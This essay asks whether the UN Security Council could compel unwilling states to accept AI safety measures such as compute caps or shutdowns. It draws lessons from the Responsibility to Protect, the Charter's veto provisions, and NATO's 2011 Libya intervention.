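# Could an International Authority Impose AI Safety Measures on Unwilling States? Lessons from the Responsibility to Protect

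## The UN's power to compel a state, and the Responsibility to Protect

Most international rules on artificial intelligence rest on consent. A government signs up, and its own officials apply the rules at home. This is a problem when a government declines. Suppose a state is training an AI system that many other governments consider dangerous, and it refuses any limit despite their objections. Who could make it comply?

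Whether a state can be compelled depends largely on what other states demand. The mildest demand is that the state report to an international body what its developers are training and with how much computing power. Inspection is a stronger demand, because outsiders enter the data centres to check. A cap on training would probably take the form of a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, above which the developer must report, get a licence or stop. The strongest demand is a shutdown, which ends a project or switches off a data centre. Drafts of AI treaties from 2025 and 2026 contain demands of this sort, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Imposing any of these demands on an unwilling state, meaning one that has not consented to a measure or has withdrawn its consent, also requires someone with leverage over it. A government can lie in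 a report or turn inspectors back at the airport, and it is very unlikely to switch off its own data centre because an international body voted for it.

Under international law, only the fifteen-member United Nations (UN) Security Council can issue binding orders to almost any state, with or without its consent. The most ambitious promise to use that power on behalf of people inside an unwilling state is the Responsibility to Protect, or R2P. In 2005 the UN's members accepted that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states may act through the Council when a state manifestly fails to do so. R2P does not cover AI, but it is a useful precedent because governments agreed unanimously that these crimes were intolerable, named the body that would stop them, and have had twenty years to act on that agreement.

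### What the Charter allows

The opening principles of the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, favour a state that refuses AI safety measures. Article 2(1) makes all members equal in sovereignty. Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against one another's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which seems to include a locally owned and staffed data centre on that state's territory. A state that has signed no AI treaty and trains AI only within its own borders breaks no rule in the Charter.

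Article 2(7) makes an exception, however, for enforcement under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace. Every member, including the refusing state, consented to this in very general terms when it joined. In Article 25 the members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and in Article 2(5) they agree not to help a state that is the target of enforcement. The General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, can only make recommendations to them. Even for the regulation of armaments, which is about as near as the Charter comes to a cap on a dangerous technology, Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to submit to the members.

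Before the Council can enforce anything, it must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41. The article's list of measures is dated, but a "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" would extend to an embargo on AI chips, and "other means of communication" to a data centre's network links. Article 42 lets the Council use force by air, sea or land, including a blockade, if it considers that such measures would be inadequate or finds that they have been, so it need not try sanctions first.

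The Security Council would decide whether an AI training run counts as a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, because the UN Charter does not define the phrase and no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the report of the Canadian-convened International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, notes that the Council had interpreted the phrase very broadly since the Cold War, and had authorised an intervention in Somalia although the effects beyond Somalia's borders were less than obvious. An essay for the New Lines Institute takes a stricter view, arguing that under the letter of the Charter, abuses inside one state do not generally qualify as international threats, and that the Council's decisions in particular cases do not set precedents. An AI system that could hurt people in other countries ought to be easier to fit under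 Article 39 than a massacre within one state, because the feared harm is international.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A vote against by any of the five vetoes the draft, but by long practice an abstention does not. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself.

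Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports that by August 2026 Russia had blocked 162 resolutions, including those blocked by the Soviet Union, and the United States had blocked 95, often to protect Israel. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989. The veto is a serious obstacle to imposing AI safety measures because the United States and China, home to most of the companies that build the most capable systems, both hold one. If either refuses the measures, the Security Council cannot lawfully compel it. If the refusing state is protected by a permanent member, the Security Council can act only if that member chooses not to use its veto. That leaves states with neither a veto nor a protector, which may not be the states of greatest concern.

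Even when the Security Council has the votes to act, it has no army of its own. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, member states undertook to make forces available to it through special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible", but they have never concluded one. When the Council authorises force, it permits willing governments to send their own troops. Sanctions also depend on member states, whose customs officers, banks and exporters have to apply them.

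### Rwanda, Srebrenica and Kosovo

Three episodes in the 1990s persuaded governments that this machinery was failing people, each in a different way.

In Rwanda in 1994 the UN had troops on the ground, though too few, and by the commission's account some permanent members and some UN staff knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide. The Council declined to act, and no member needed to use a veto to stop it. Patrick Quinton-Brown (2022), in *A Southern Conception of "Sovereignty as Responsibility"*, recalls that Nigeria had proposed a draft under Chapter VII on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states. The draft would have enlarged the UN force and let it protect civilians. Rwanda itself held a seat on the Council, and its delegates argued that the killing was a domestic matter, a direct use of the Article 2(7) defence. The argument did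 not need to be strong, because few governments were eager to send soldiers.

At Srebrenica in Bosnia, in 1995, the failure came after the Council had acted. It had declared the town a safe area and peacekeepers were there, but they could not prevent the massacre of thousands of people who had come for shelter. *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009), a report by UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, revisited the inquiries into Rwanda and Srebrenica. The Rwanda inquiry had blamed a lack of resources and political commitment. The Srebrenica inquiry described a "gulf between mandate and means", a mandate being the task and powers that the Council gives a mission, and criticised "an institutional ideology of impartiality even when confronted with attempted genocide".

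In 1999 NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, used force against Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians. The Council's members could not agree, so NATO acted without authorisation. The commission later remarked that the allies had asserted a legal justification without really arguing it. An independent commission on Kosovo concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate", because it was neither self-defence nor approved by the Council, but was, in the panel's view, a genuine rescue. Supporters of the war liked the phrase, but it is less comforting to a government that expects to be attacked, because it leaves the attackers to decide when an attack is legitimate.

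Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, raised both problems with the General Assembly that September. He asked what outsiders should do about another Rwanda if they may never override sovereignty, and who would stop the next group of states, with a worse cause, if one group may override it on its own authority.

Part of the answer already existed in the work of Francis Deng, a Sudanese scholar and diplomat who represented the Secretary-General on people displaced inside their own countries. Such people have crossed no border, so they remain under the government that may have driven them out. In 1996, Deng and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, proposed treating sovereignty as responsibility: a state earns respect for its borders by looking after the people who live within them. Gabriel Mares (2024), in *Recovering African contestation and innovation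 in global politics*, traces the idea to Deng's work on the damage that colonial rule had done to African states, and finds little in it about armed intervention. Deng wanted states to build institutions that could handle conflict, with help from their regions, and did not propose that foreigners remove governments. Supporters and critics of R2P have both tended to overlook this. The idea is also incomplete as a basis for compelling states. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister and co-chair of the Canadian-backed commission, credits Deng with the groundwork in *The Birth of R2P* (2026), but notes that the theory left out the hard issue of what outsiders may do when a state does not do its part.

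### What the commission proposed and what governments accepted

The commission published its answer in December 2001. It starts from Deng's position that a state has the primary duty to protect its people, and that when it is "unwilling or unable" to do so, the principle of non-intervention gives way. Evans had suggested the title "The Responsibility to Protect" to a sceptical room at the first meeting, as less abrasive than the "right to intervene" that Western politicians had been claiming. Sulyok (2014), in *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*, reads the new phrase as an attempt to push the old and controversial doctrine of humanitarian intervention to the margins.

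The commissioners set six tests for military force. There must be a just cause, which they limited to large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, under way or imminent. The main purpose must be to stop the suffering. Force must be a last resort, and its scale and duration must be the minimum needed. It must have reasonable prospects of success without making matters worse. It must also have the right authority, and the commissioners knew of no better body to authorize it than the Security Council.

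The commission that proposed the Responsibility to Protect still acknowledged the Security Council's faults. It wanted the five permanent members to agree not to veto an intervention with majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake, an idea suggested by a senior representative of one of the five. If the Council still refused to act or took too long, the matter could go to the General Assembly in emergency session under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" procedure, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. Beyond these options, the commission offered only a warning that if the Council stood by during a massacre, "concerned states may not rule out other means".

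That sentence was hard to agree on. Evans recalls that the American commissioner, Lee Hamilton, held out until the last hour of the last meeting over whether a coalition should be free to bypass a veto without breaking the law. Evans and Hamilton worked out the formula in private. It leaves open whether a successful intervention without the Council's approval would be lawful, but implies that it would damage the UN's standing. Evans now thinks the wording is tortured and would prefer something like a plea in mitigation, as when a driver admits running a red light but explains that a woman was in labour on the back seat.

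Governments then took four years to adopt the idea. A panel that Annan appointed in 2003 endorsed it, though the Chinese member, former foreign minister Qian Qichen, was silent when the chair tested for consensus. Evans is still not entirely sure that the silence was deliberate. At the World Summit in September 2005, a small group of developing countries, with Russia, fought the proposal nearly to the end, while sub-Saharan African states, led by South Africa, pressed for it. The General Assembly adopted it as two paragraphs, 138 and 139, of a long resolution. Evans calls their wording "an almost impenetrable dog's breakfast". The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005) contains the text.

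| | The commission, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, actual or imminent, which the state is unwilling or unable to stop | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity, with the state manifestly failing to protect |
| Conditions for force | Just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects | Peaceful means are inadequate |
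| The veto | Permanent members hold back unless their vital interests are at stake | No mention |
| If the Council fails to act | General Assembly, regional bodies, and a warning that others may step in | No mention |
| Afterwards | A duty to rebuild | No mention |

Evans insists that there is no substance in the complaint that the summit fell short, but he grants that the conditions for force were the most important omission. Leaving out the alternatives to the Security Council mattered less in practice than it might appear. The commissioners themselves had doubted that two-thirds of the General Assembly would ever back a war that the Council would not, and the Assembly cannot order anyone to act. The conditions for force would have been useful. Outsiders could have cited them to challenge a refusal to authorise force when the tests were met, and the target's friends could have cited them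 to object to a war that had gone beyond its purpose. When the Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, it had no agreed list of conditions to work from.

The text that remained is vaguer than it first appears. Paragraph 139 gives the international community a duty to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means, which it "has the responsibility" to do. For collective action under Chapter VII, governments say only that they are "prepared to" take it "on a case-by-case basis", which the New Lines essayist reads as discretion. The Security Council could therefore stop one massacre and ignore the next without breaking any promise in the text.

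"Manifestly fail" has a different weakness: nobody has the job of certifying the failure. (The wording Ban quoted four years later, "are manifestly failing", is the one that stuck.) The commission wanted an impartial body to report on the facts and considered the Red Cross, which was absolutely unwilling because taking part in political decisions would cost it its access to war zones. In the end, the commissioners could not think of any institution that could put the facts beyond dispute. Ban did not try to fix the threshold either. In 2009 he saw no room for "tightly defined 'triggers' for action", because he thought officials should focus on saving lives, not on following a sequence of procedures.

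An AI agreement might make it easier to establish that a state had crossed the line, because a training run either exceeds a compute threshold or does not, provided that somebody can measure it. The Council would still have to vote "case-by-case" on what happened next. If the dispute were about danger in general, with no agreed threshold, the evidence would be weaker than for atrocities. The commissioners accepted action before a massacre where there was clear evidence that one was likely, and there are usually signs to point to, such as militias, broadcasts or people in flight. The case against an AI system that has harmed nobody yet would rest on a forecast, and the refusing government would have its own experts to dispute it.

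### Force against a major power

One of the six tests is that force must have reasonable prospects of success, and the commissioners held that it cannot be right if it sets off a larger war. They wrote that this test, applied honestly, would probably rule out military action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, even if every other condition were met, and against other major powers too. They accepted that some people cannot be rescued without unacceptable harm. They thought sanctions and other pressure could still be tried, and gave the example of Indonesia, which had come under such pressure over East Timor.

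They knew that this was a double standard, but replied that being unable to intervene everywhere it would be justified is no reason to intervene nowhere. For atrocities this is a good reply, because saving people in a small country still helps them, whatever is happening in a large one.

The commission's reasoning does not carry over well to AI. If an AI system could do harm everywhere, a cap that holds in a dozen minor states but fails in the two or three with the most computing power gives nobody much protection, and may only leave those two or three with fewer competitors. Enforcement against weak states would still have some value, since it could slow the spread of a dangerous capability. But the states that this reasoning puts out of reach of force are, more or less, the ones where enforcement matters most.

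### Three pillars and no new power

Most diplomats now describe R2P in terms of three pillars, which date from a 2009 United Nations report. Edward Luck, the Secretary-General's special adviser, drafted the report for Ban and sorted the contents of the two paragraphs into these pillars. Under pillar one, each state protects its own population from the four crimes. Under pillar two, other states help it do so with training, mediation, or support for courts and police. Pillar three is a "timely and decisive" collective response when a state is manifestly failing to protect its population. That response can range from fact-finding missions and mediation to sanctions and force. Ban wanted no fixed order among the pillars.

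The favourite example was Kenya, where violence followed the disputed election of 2007. Annan mediated for the African Union, Ban and Deng warned politicians that they might have to answer for incitement, and the violence subsided. Mares notes that no UN resolution invoked R2P, although Annan and others described their work in those terms. Kenya had accepted the mediators, so the case is good evidence of what early outside help can achieve with a willing government but provides no evidence about unwilling ones.

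Ban also insisted that R2P applies only to the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise", and that extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 agreement. The commission had included overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes among the possible grounds for intervention if a state would not cope or call for help. When the General Assembly debated Ban's report that summer, China's delegate also supported the narrow reading and warned states against expanding the concept. A government that wanted to bring dangerous AI under R2P would therefore be asking for the kind of expansion that both the Secretary-General and a permanent member of the Security Council had opposed.

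The 2005 text added little in law. UN officials describe it, in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, as a political commitment that rests on duties states already had under treaties such as the Genocide Convention. Ban stressed that it did not change the Charter's limits on force. A General Assembly resolution cannot bind the Security Council, and the New Lines essayist thinks only an amendment to the Charter could make the four crimes a formal ground for enforcement in their own right. Until then the Council has to find a threat to the peace, which it has been able to do since 1945, including in 1994. The permanent members also kept their veto. Ban urged them not to use it in cases involving the four crimes, and later campaigns have asked the same.

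R2P is a promise without legal force, but its defenders think it matters. Ramesh Thakur (2024), in *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point*, argues that it ruled out interventions without UN authorisation, like the one in Kosovo. Any coalition could declare a humanitarian intervention, but only the UN can authorise action in the name of R2P. Thakur served on the commission that proposed R2P, so he is not a neutral judge, though his reading matches the text. R2P also has respectable support in the General Assembly, which voted in 2021 to make it a yearly agenda item by 115 votes to 15, with 28 abstentions.

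Quinton-Brown doubts that the states voting for the Responsibility to Protect all mean the same thing by it. On this reading, the 2005 paragraphs accommodated two incompatible ideas. Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America accepted that sovereignty carries duties and that outsiders may step in to save lives, but not that outsiders may run the country or replace its government. The commission had gone further, writing that an intervention suspends sovereignty while it lasts. Both camps could sign paragraph 139, leaving their disagreement to surface in the first case where it mattered.

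A similar gap could open under an AI agreement. States might all accept that they must not build dangerous systems and still disagree about whether foreigners may take control of a data centre to ensure compliance.

### Four questions

Kosovo is a convenient case for trying out four questions: who authorised the measure, who could carry it out, how long it lasted, and who accepted it as legitimate. These questions apply equally well to a bombing campaign, an aid convoy and a cap on AI training.

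NATO intervened in Kosovo without the approval of the UN Security Council, which alone could have authorised the operation lawfully, and its legality has been disputed ever since. Intervention also depends on whether states have the means and the will to act, which is easy to overlook in a legal argument. NATO had the aircraft and was willing to use them against a much weaker state, which is why Kosovo got an intervention and Rwanda did not. An order to cap AI training would likewise need governments that were able and willing to detect large training runs and cut off the supply of chips.

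Duration matters more for AI than it did in 1999. A bombing campaign can end once the other side gives in, but a cap on training has to hold for as long as anyone might exceed it, possibly for decades. Security Council mandates usually expire, and any permanent member can veto a renewal. A government that consented to the cap may also withdraw its consent.

The commissioners held that because the UN has little coercive power of its own, its authority comes from others accepting its approval as legitimate. Sanctions depend on that acceptance because dozens of governments have to apply them. NATO's war was only partly accepted as legitimate. Three months after the bombing stopped, the G77, a group of 132 developing states, condemned "the so-called right of humanitarian intervention". The Non-Aligned Movement was split, as its Islamic members overwhelmingly supported the intervention and most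 of the others, led by Cuba, Belarus and India, opposed it.

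## Libya, 2011: force authorised by the Security Council

On 17 March 2011 the Security Council authorised force in Libya to protect civilians from their own government. It had never before authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning national government. NATO had gone to war over Kosovo twelve years earlier without the Council's approval, but this time much the same group of governments asked for it first.

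### From the first protests to Resolution 1973

Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969. In mid-February 2011, just after uprisings had toppled the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, police in the eastern city of Benghazi arrested a lawyer who represented the families of prisoners killed in a 1996 massacre. Protests followed and security forces fired on the crowds. Parts of the army changed sides, and within about a week the opposition held Benghazi and much of the east. On 22 February Gaddafi promised on television to hunt his opponents house by house.

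The Council's first response, Resolution 1970 of 26 February, was unanimous. It imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi's circle, banned them from travelling and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. China, Russia and the United States all voted for the referral, although none of them belongs to the court. Agreement was easier because Libya's diplomats in New York had broken with Gaddafi and were asking the Council to act. In 1994, by contrast, Rwanda's delegates had sat on the Council and defended their government.

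Resolution 1970 did not authorise force, and Gaddafi ignored it. By mid-March his troops had retaken several towns and were closing in on Benghazi. On 10 March the African Union rejected foreign military intervention and set up a committee of heads of state to mediate. But two days later the League of Arab States asked the Council for a no-fly zone and for safe areas in places exposed to shelling.

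France, Britain and the United States pressed for more than the League had requested. *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (United Nations, 2011) contains the adopted text. After finding a threat to international peace and invoking Chapter VII, the Council demanded a ceasefire and banned flights over Libya. Paragraph 4, the most important, authorised member states, acting alone or through regional organisations, to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, including Benghazi. It excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form" anywhere in Libya. It also let states act despite the arms embargo, wording that mattered later, when some of them wanted to arm the rebels.

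Ten members voted for Resolution 1973, one more than it needed. They included Lebanon, which had championed the Arab League's request, and all three African members (Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa). Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

The abstainers' complaints look sound in hindsight. India's delegate pointed out that the Council was voting before it had received a report from the Secretary-General's envoy to Libya. Germany foresaw a long war that might draw in the region. Vitaly Churkin, for Russia, said nobody had told him who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, thought the measures went beyond what the Arab League had called for, and feared "causing more harm than good" to the civilians concerned.

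Either China or Russia could have vetoed the resolution. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said he had serious difficulty with it but had not blocked it, out of regard for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. This was a generous reading of the African Union's position, though the votes of the Council's three African members gave it some support. Churkin said only that Russia had not prevented the adoption and would have preferred a simple ceasefire. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, and President Dmitry Medvedev publicly rebuked him.

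Gaddafi had also quarrelled with most of the Arab world and had no patron among the permanent members, so China and Russia lost little by abstaining. The Charter's enforcement powers work best against states like Libya, which have neither a veto nor a protector with one. The Council would treat a state that defied limits on AI the same way only if that state were as isolated as Gaddafi was.

### The campaign

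French aircraft struck an armoured column outside Benghazi on 19 March, and American and British missiles hit Libya's air defences that night. The African Union's mediators had planned to fly to Tripoli the next day, but the coalition did not clear their flight. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March and flew about 26,500 sorties over seven months. Roughly 9,700 of these were strike sorties, flights sent to find and hit targets, though not every one dropped a bomb.

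The air campaign stopped the advance on Benghazi within a day or so, but it did not end the war. Gaddafi's forces besieged Misrata, a rebel city in the west, while the front in the east moved back and forth along the coast road. On 10 April, South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, announced that Gaddafi had accepted the African Union's plan for a ceasefire followed by talks. The rebels turned it down the next day because it would have left him in power.

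A few days later Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy, the leaders of the three main intervening powers, made much the same demand in *Joint article on Libya*. They wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians, not "to remove Qadhafi by force". But they also wrote that it was impossible to imagine a future for Libya with him in power, and that NATO must keep up its operations as long as he remained. This left the mandate's purpose the same but changed the condition for ending the war. Even if Gaddafi had pulled his troops back to barracks, as the three leaders also demanded, the bombing would not have ended until he had gone.

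In June the French government admitted that it had parachuted weapons to rebels in the western mountains. Qatar sent arms and soldiers. The rebels took Tripoli in late August. On 20 October Gaddafi tried to leave Sirte, his last stronghold, and NATO aircraft hit his convoy. Fighters from Misrata captured him alive, and he died in their custody. A week later the Council voted unanimously to end the authorisation at midnight on 31 October.

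### Protection or regime change?

Defenders of the campaign point out that Gaddafi's army was the main threat to civilians. As long as he commanded it, it could return to any city that the aircraft stopped watching, and patrols over Benghazi did not protect people in Misrata. Lord Richards, who led Britain's armed forces in 2011, told a House of Commons inquiry how this reasoning took hold (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). He said that "one thing morphed almost ineluctably into the other" once people realised that protecting civilians meant confronting the regime, and that confronting it probably meant changing it.

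Critics answer that removing the government was inconsistent with the rest of the resolution, in which the Council reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty and political independence, asked for a ceasefire, and supported talks that would lead to reforms. Some of the states that voted for the text, including South Africa, later complained that NATO had abused it.

The best evidence that there was an alternative comes from Richards. The British military plan had five phases: evacuate British nationals, save Benghazi, pause to negotiate, change the regime and stabilise the country. He wanted the pause so that politics could "reassert itself", and the bombing could resume if Gaddafi still threatened civilians. Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and events moved too fast for the idea to gain much support in London. Richards thought the coalition could have insisted on some sort of ceasefire, because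 the rebels depended on its aircraft, but the rebels were winning and saw no need to stop.

A pause might well have failed, because Gaddafi's government had announced a ceasefire on 18 March and his troops attacked Benghazi the next morning. But NATO had the aircraft to enforce a second ceasefire and would have lost little by trying.

The defence is weakest for the last two months of the war. By September the remaining loyalists were under siege, mostly in Sirte, and NATO went on striking them while rebel militias shelled a city full of civilians. Misrata's militias drove out the whole population of nearby Tawergha, some 30,000 people, whom they accused of fighting for Gaddafi. Paragraph 4 covered these civilians too, but NATO did not use force against their attackers. At that stage the campaign is much easier to explain as support for one side in a civil war.

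NATO's air campaign was not indiscriminate. A UN commission of inquiry examined twenty of its strikes, confirmed that five had killed a total of sixty civilians, and concluded that the alliance had tried hard to avoid such deaths.

### The Commons inquiry

The Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, published its report on the war in September 2016. According to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*, the MPs concluded that the government had acted on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence", overstated the threat to civilians, and missed a significant Islamist element among the rebels. They also concluded that a limited intervention had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change" with no plan for what came after. The committee held David Cameron responsible for the lack of a coherent strategy,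 although its chair, Crispin Blunt, belonged to the same party.

Richards told the committee that he had asked about Libya's tribes at one meeting and heard from an expert that they were "not a factor in this campaign". He estimated that Libya has more than a hundred tribes, and the chair remarked that this sounded just like Afghanistan. Richards said that ministers saw the war as good against bad, and admitted that he had not known much about Libya either. He also remembered a lot of talk about Srebrenica, and said that nobody in the room wanted to be responsible for another massacre like it. He defended acting on partial knowledge, saying that waiting for better information would have meant losing the chance to save Benghazi.

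The committee's doubt that there would have been a massacre is harder to assess. It noted that Gaddafi's forces had retaken other towns, including Ajdabiya, without attacking civilians there, and that his threats had been worse than his conduct. That is relevant, but Benghazi was the capital of the rebellion and by far the most likely place for revenge. The American political scientist Alan Kuperman went further than the MPs, estimating in 2013 that NATO's intervention had made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. He assumed that Gaddafi was about to win and would then have stopped killing. Both that assumption and the fear of a massacre are guesses about what Gaddafi's army would have done if it had taken Benghazi.

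Any government that acts early against a dangerous AI project will face the same problem. If it stops the project and nothing bad happens, it cannot prove that something bad would have happened otherwise.

The British government accepted many of the committee's recommendations about Libya's present and future but rejected its criticisms of the decision to intervene. It said that its actions had "undoubtedly" saved lives and that Gaddafi had the means and motive to carry out his threats. Sharecast News's *UK govt failing to learn Libya lessons, say MPs* (2016) reports that it also denied intervening without proper analysis, citing the "real-time and evolving" assessments it had received. An earlier Foreign Office memorandum, published by the UK Parliament, had given the same grounds for seeking Resolution 1973, saying that Gaddafi had disregarded Resolution 1970 and was preparing to assault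 Benghazi.

The government's answer on drift is less convincing. According to Wired-GOV's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), the government said that its thinking moved to regime change only in June 2011, once the regime had "lost all legitimacy". But Britain's ambassador had told the Council on 17 March, the night of the vote, that the regime had lost its legitimacy. Cameron signed the joint article in April, and Richards told the MPs that by then everyone was focused on regime change.

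The inquiry also had critics outside government. In *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report*, published in The National, H. A. Hellyer, a scholar of Arab politics, praised the MPs for holding ministers to account but called their report "critically flawed". He thought Britain's failings lay mainly in how it had intervened. Richards, who held a similar view, considered the campaign a tactical success and thought the real question was why Britain, after Iraq and Afghanistan, had again been unable to manage the peace.

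### After Gaddafi

Libya held a reasonably orderly election in 2012, but its government never got control of the militias that had won the war. In 2014 the country split between rival administrations in the east and the west, and a civil war followed. Islamic State took Sirte in 2015 and held it for more than a year. Oil provides nearly all the state's income, and output fell from about 1.6 million barrels a day before the uprising to roughly 400,000 in 2015. Libya dropped from 53rd in 2010 to 94th in 2015 on the UN's Human Development Index. In 2016 the UN estimated that 2.4 million of Libya's 6.3 million people needed protection or aid. The rival sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, but the national elections planned for December 2021 did not take place.

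Observers disagree about how much of this to blame on the intervention. Gaddafi had hollowed out the state over four decades, and a longer war without NATO could have wrecked it as well. Still, the governments that helped to remove him had no force ready to keep order afterwards, partly because the Council had banned an occupation force. Nigeria had welcomed the ban, and Lebanon had assured the Council that foreigners would not occupy "even an inch" of Libya. The ban and the new authorities' own dislike of foreign troops made a large stabilisation force close to unthinkable.

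The fate of Libya's weapons is the part of this case most relevant to AI. When the regime collapsed, militias took over its arsenals, and traffickers carried some of the weapons to other parts of North Africa, West Africa and the Middle East. The British government said it had worked with the UN and NATO to track and secure them, but Richards could not remember Britain "doing anything" about them.

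A government that hides a forbidden AI project controls the chips, the trained model and the officials who know where everything is. If outsiders bring that government down, they may lose track of all three. A model is much easier to smuggle than a missile, because it is a file that somebody can copy.

### Brazil's proposal

In November 2011, days after the NATO operation ended, Brazil sent the UN a short paper called "Responsibility while protecting". President Dilma Rousseff had raised the idea at the General Assembly that September. Brazil accepted R2P but wanted rules for those carrying it out.

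Brazil's paper set out conditions much like those the Canadian-backed commission had proposed in 2001 and the World Summit had dropped. States should exhaust peaceful means before using force, and force should be proportionate, stay within the Council's objectives and never do more harm than it was authorised to prevent. Brazil also made a new demand in response to the Libyan intervention. It wanted better procedures for the Council to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions, and it wanted those states to be accountable for what they did.

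Western governments disliked the suggestion in Brazil's proposal that the three pillars had to follow one another in strict order, because it might oblige them to try every peaceful option while a massacre went on. Ban had made the same objection to a fixed sequence in 2009. Western governments also disliked the idea of supervision by governments that were not supplying aircraft. Brazil held a discussion in New York in February 2012 and later softened its position on sequence. Gareth Evans was among those who thought the proposal could help rebuild agreement between the West and the big developing countries. But Brazil gradually stopped promoting it, and largely dropped it after a change of foreign minister in 2013. The Council has adopted neither the conditions nor the monitoring.

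Unfortunately, the dispute over sequence took up much of the discussion, although monitoring would have been the more useful reform. The conditions are open to interpretation, and NATO would have said, probably sincerely, that its campaign met all of them. Monitoring would have required NATO to make that case to the Council at regular intervals, with Brazil and India present.

### Did Libya destroy R2P?

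People often say that the Libya intervention killed R2P. Russia and China cited it as one reason for their first veto on Syria, in October 2011, though how much it explains the veto is a separate question. Brazil, India and South Africa also complained about the intervention. Since the intervention, the Council has not authorised force against a functioning national government to protect its people.

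The Security Council continued to refer to R2P after the Libya intervention. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Resolutions and Presidential Statements Referencing R2P* (2025) lists such texts for only two years before Libya, 2006 and 2009, and then for every year from 2011 to 2025. An undated issue of the Centre's newsletter, *R2P in Focus, No. 4*, counted fifty Council resolutions, nearly all of which must date from 2011 or later. Maggie Powers studied the use of R2P in the Security Council and the Human Rights Council in the years after the intervention, and found no decline in governments' rhetorical acceptance of it or in the policies they authorised under its name.

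These counts show very little about whether the Council would again override a government that refused to protect its people. The Global Centre exists to promote R2P, and its newsletter counted any direct reference to a state's responsibility to protect civilians from atrocities. Resolution 1973 itself contains only that kind of reference, in a preamble that reiterates the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect the Libyan population. Its operative text authorises force without mentioning any responsibility of other states. Many later references come from mandates for peacekeepers in countries whose governments had agreed to have them. A diplomat can put such a phrase into a preamble without burdening anyone, so fifty repetitions of it are evidence that governments do not mind being told to protect their own people.

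Jennifer Welsh, a Canadian political scientist who was the Secretary-General's special adviser on R2P from 2013 to 2016, frames the question better. She has studied the robustness of R2P, meaning how well it holds up when governments dispute or break it. In her account, R2P is a complex norm, a bundle of different demands that roughly match the three pillars, so a fight over the collective response to a failing state need not weaken the other two pillars. She also separates whether states accept a norm from what they think it requires in a given case, since taking a norm seriously can lead governments to quarrel fiercely over its application.

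On this analysis, the war in Libya damaged one part of R2P but not the rest, which fits the record. Brazil is the clearest example, because it responded to the war by proposing rules for R2P instead of rejecting it.

Welsh goes on to argue that the demand on outsiders is best understood as a duty to consider a response. The Council does not breach this duty if it weighs the facts in good faith and decides against force. This reading fits the phrase "case-by-case" in the 2005 text and explains why the norm has survived inaction. But it also makes the norm very hard to discredit, because the Council can meet its responsibility every time by considering a response, even if it protects nobody.

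The damaged part of the Responsibility to Protect was outside enforcement, which was the part that mattered to people inside an unwilling state. Enforcement would matter in the same way to an AI agreement. Most governments could keep endorsing safe development for decades after becoming unwilling to let others enforce it.

### Who decides what a mandate means

The Security Council has no forces of its own, so it delegated the job of stopping the advance on Benghazi to member states. What "protect civilians" meant then depended on the states that intervened.

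Only eight of NATO's twenty-eight members flew strike missions, and they relied on the United States for most of the refuelling and surveillance. In June 2011 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that many allies were running short of munitions after eleven weeks against a poorly armed regime. Evidence from David Richards, then head of Britain's armed forces, suggests that control was loose even among the states taking part. French aircraft started bombing four hours before the British expected. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates played a major part in the ground war, for which the Council had no plan. Britain could not get its proposed pause in the fighting adopted, and Richards said that the decision was not entirely Britain's to make because it had no ground troops. India, which was outside the coalition, was therefore unlikely to get a pause either.

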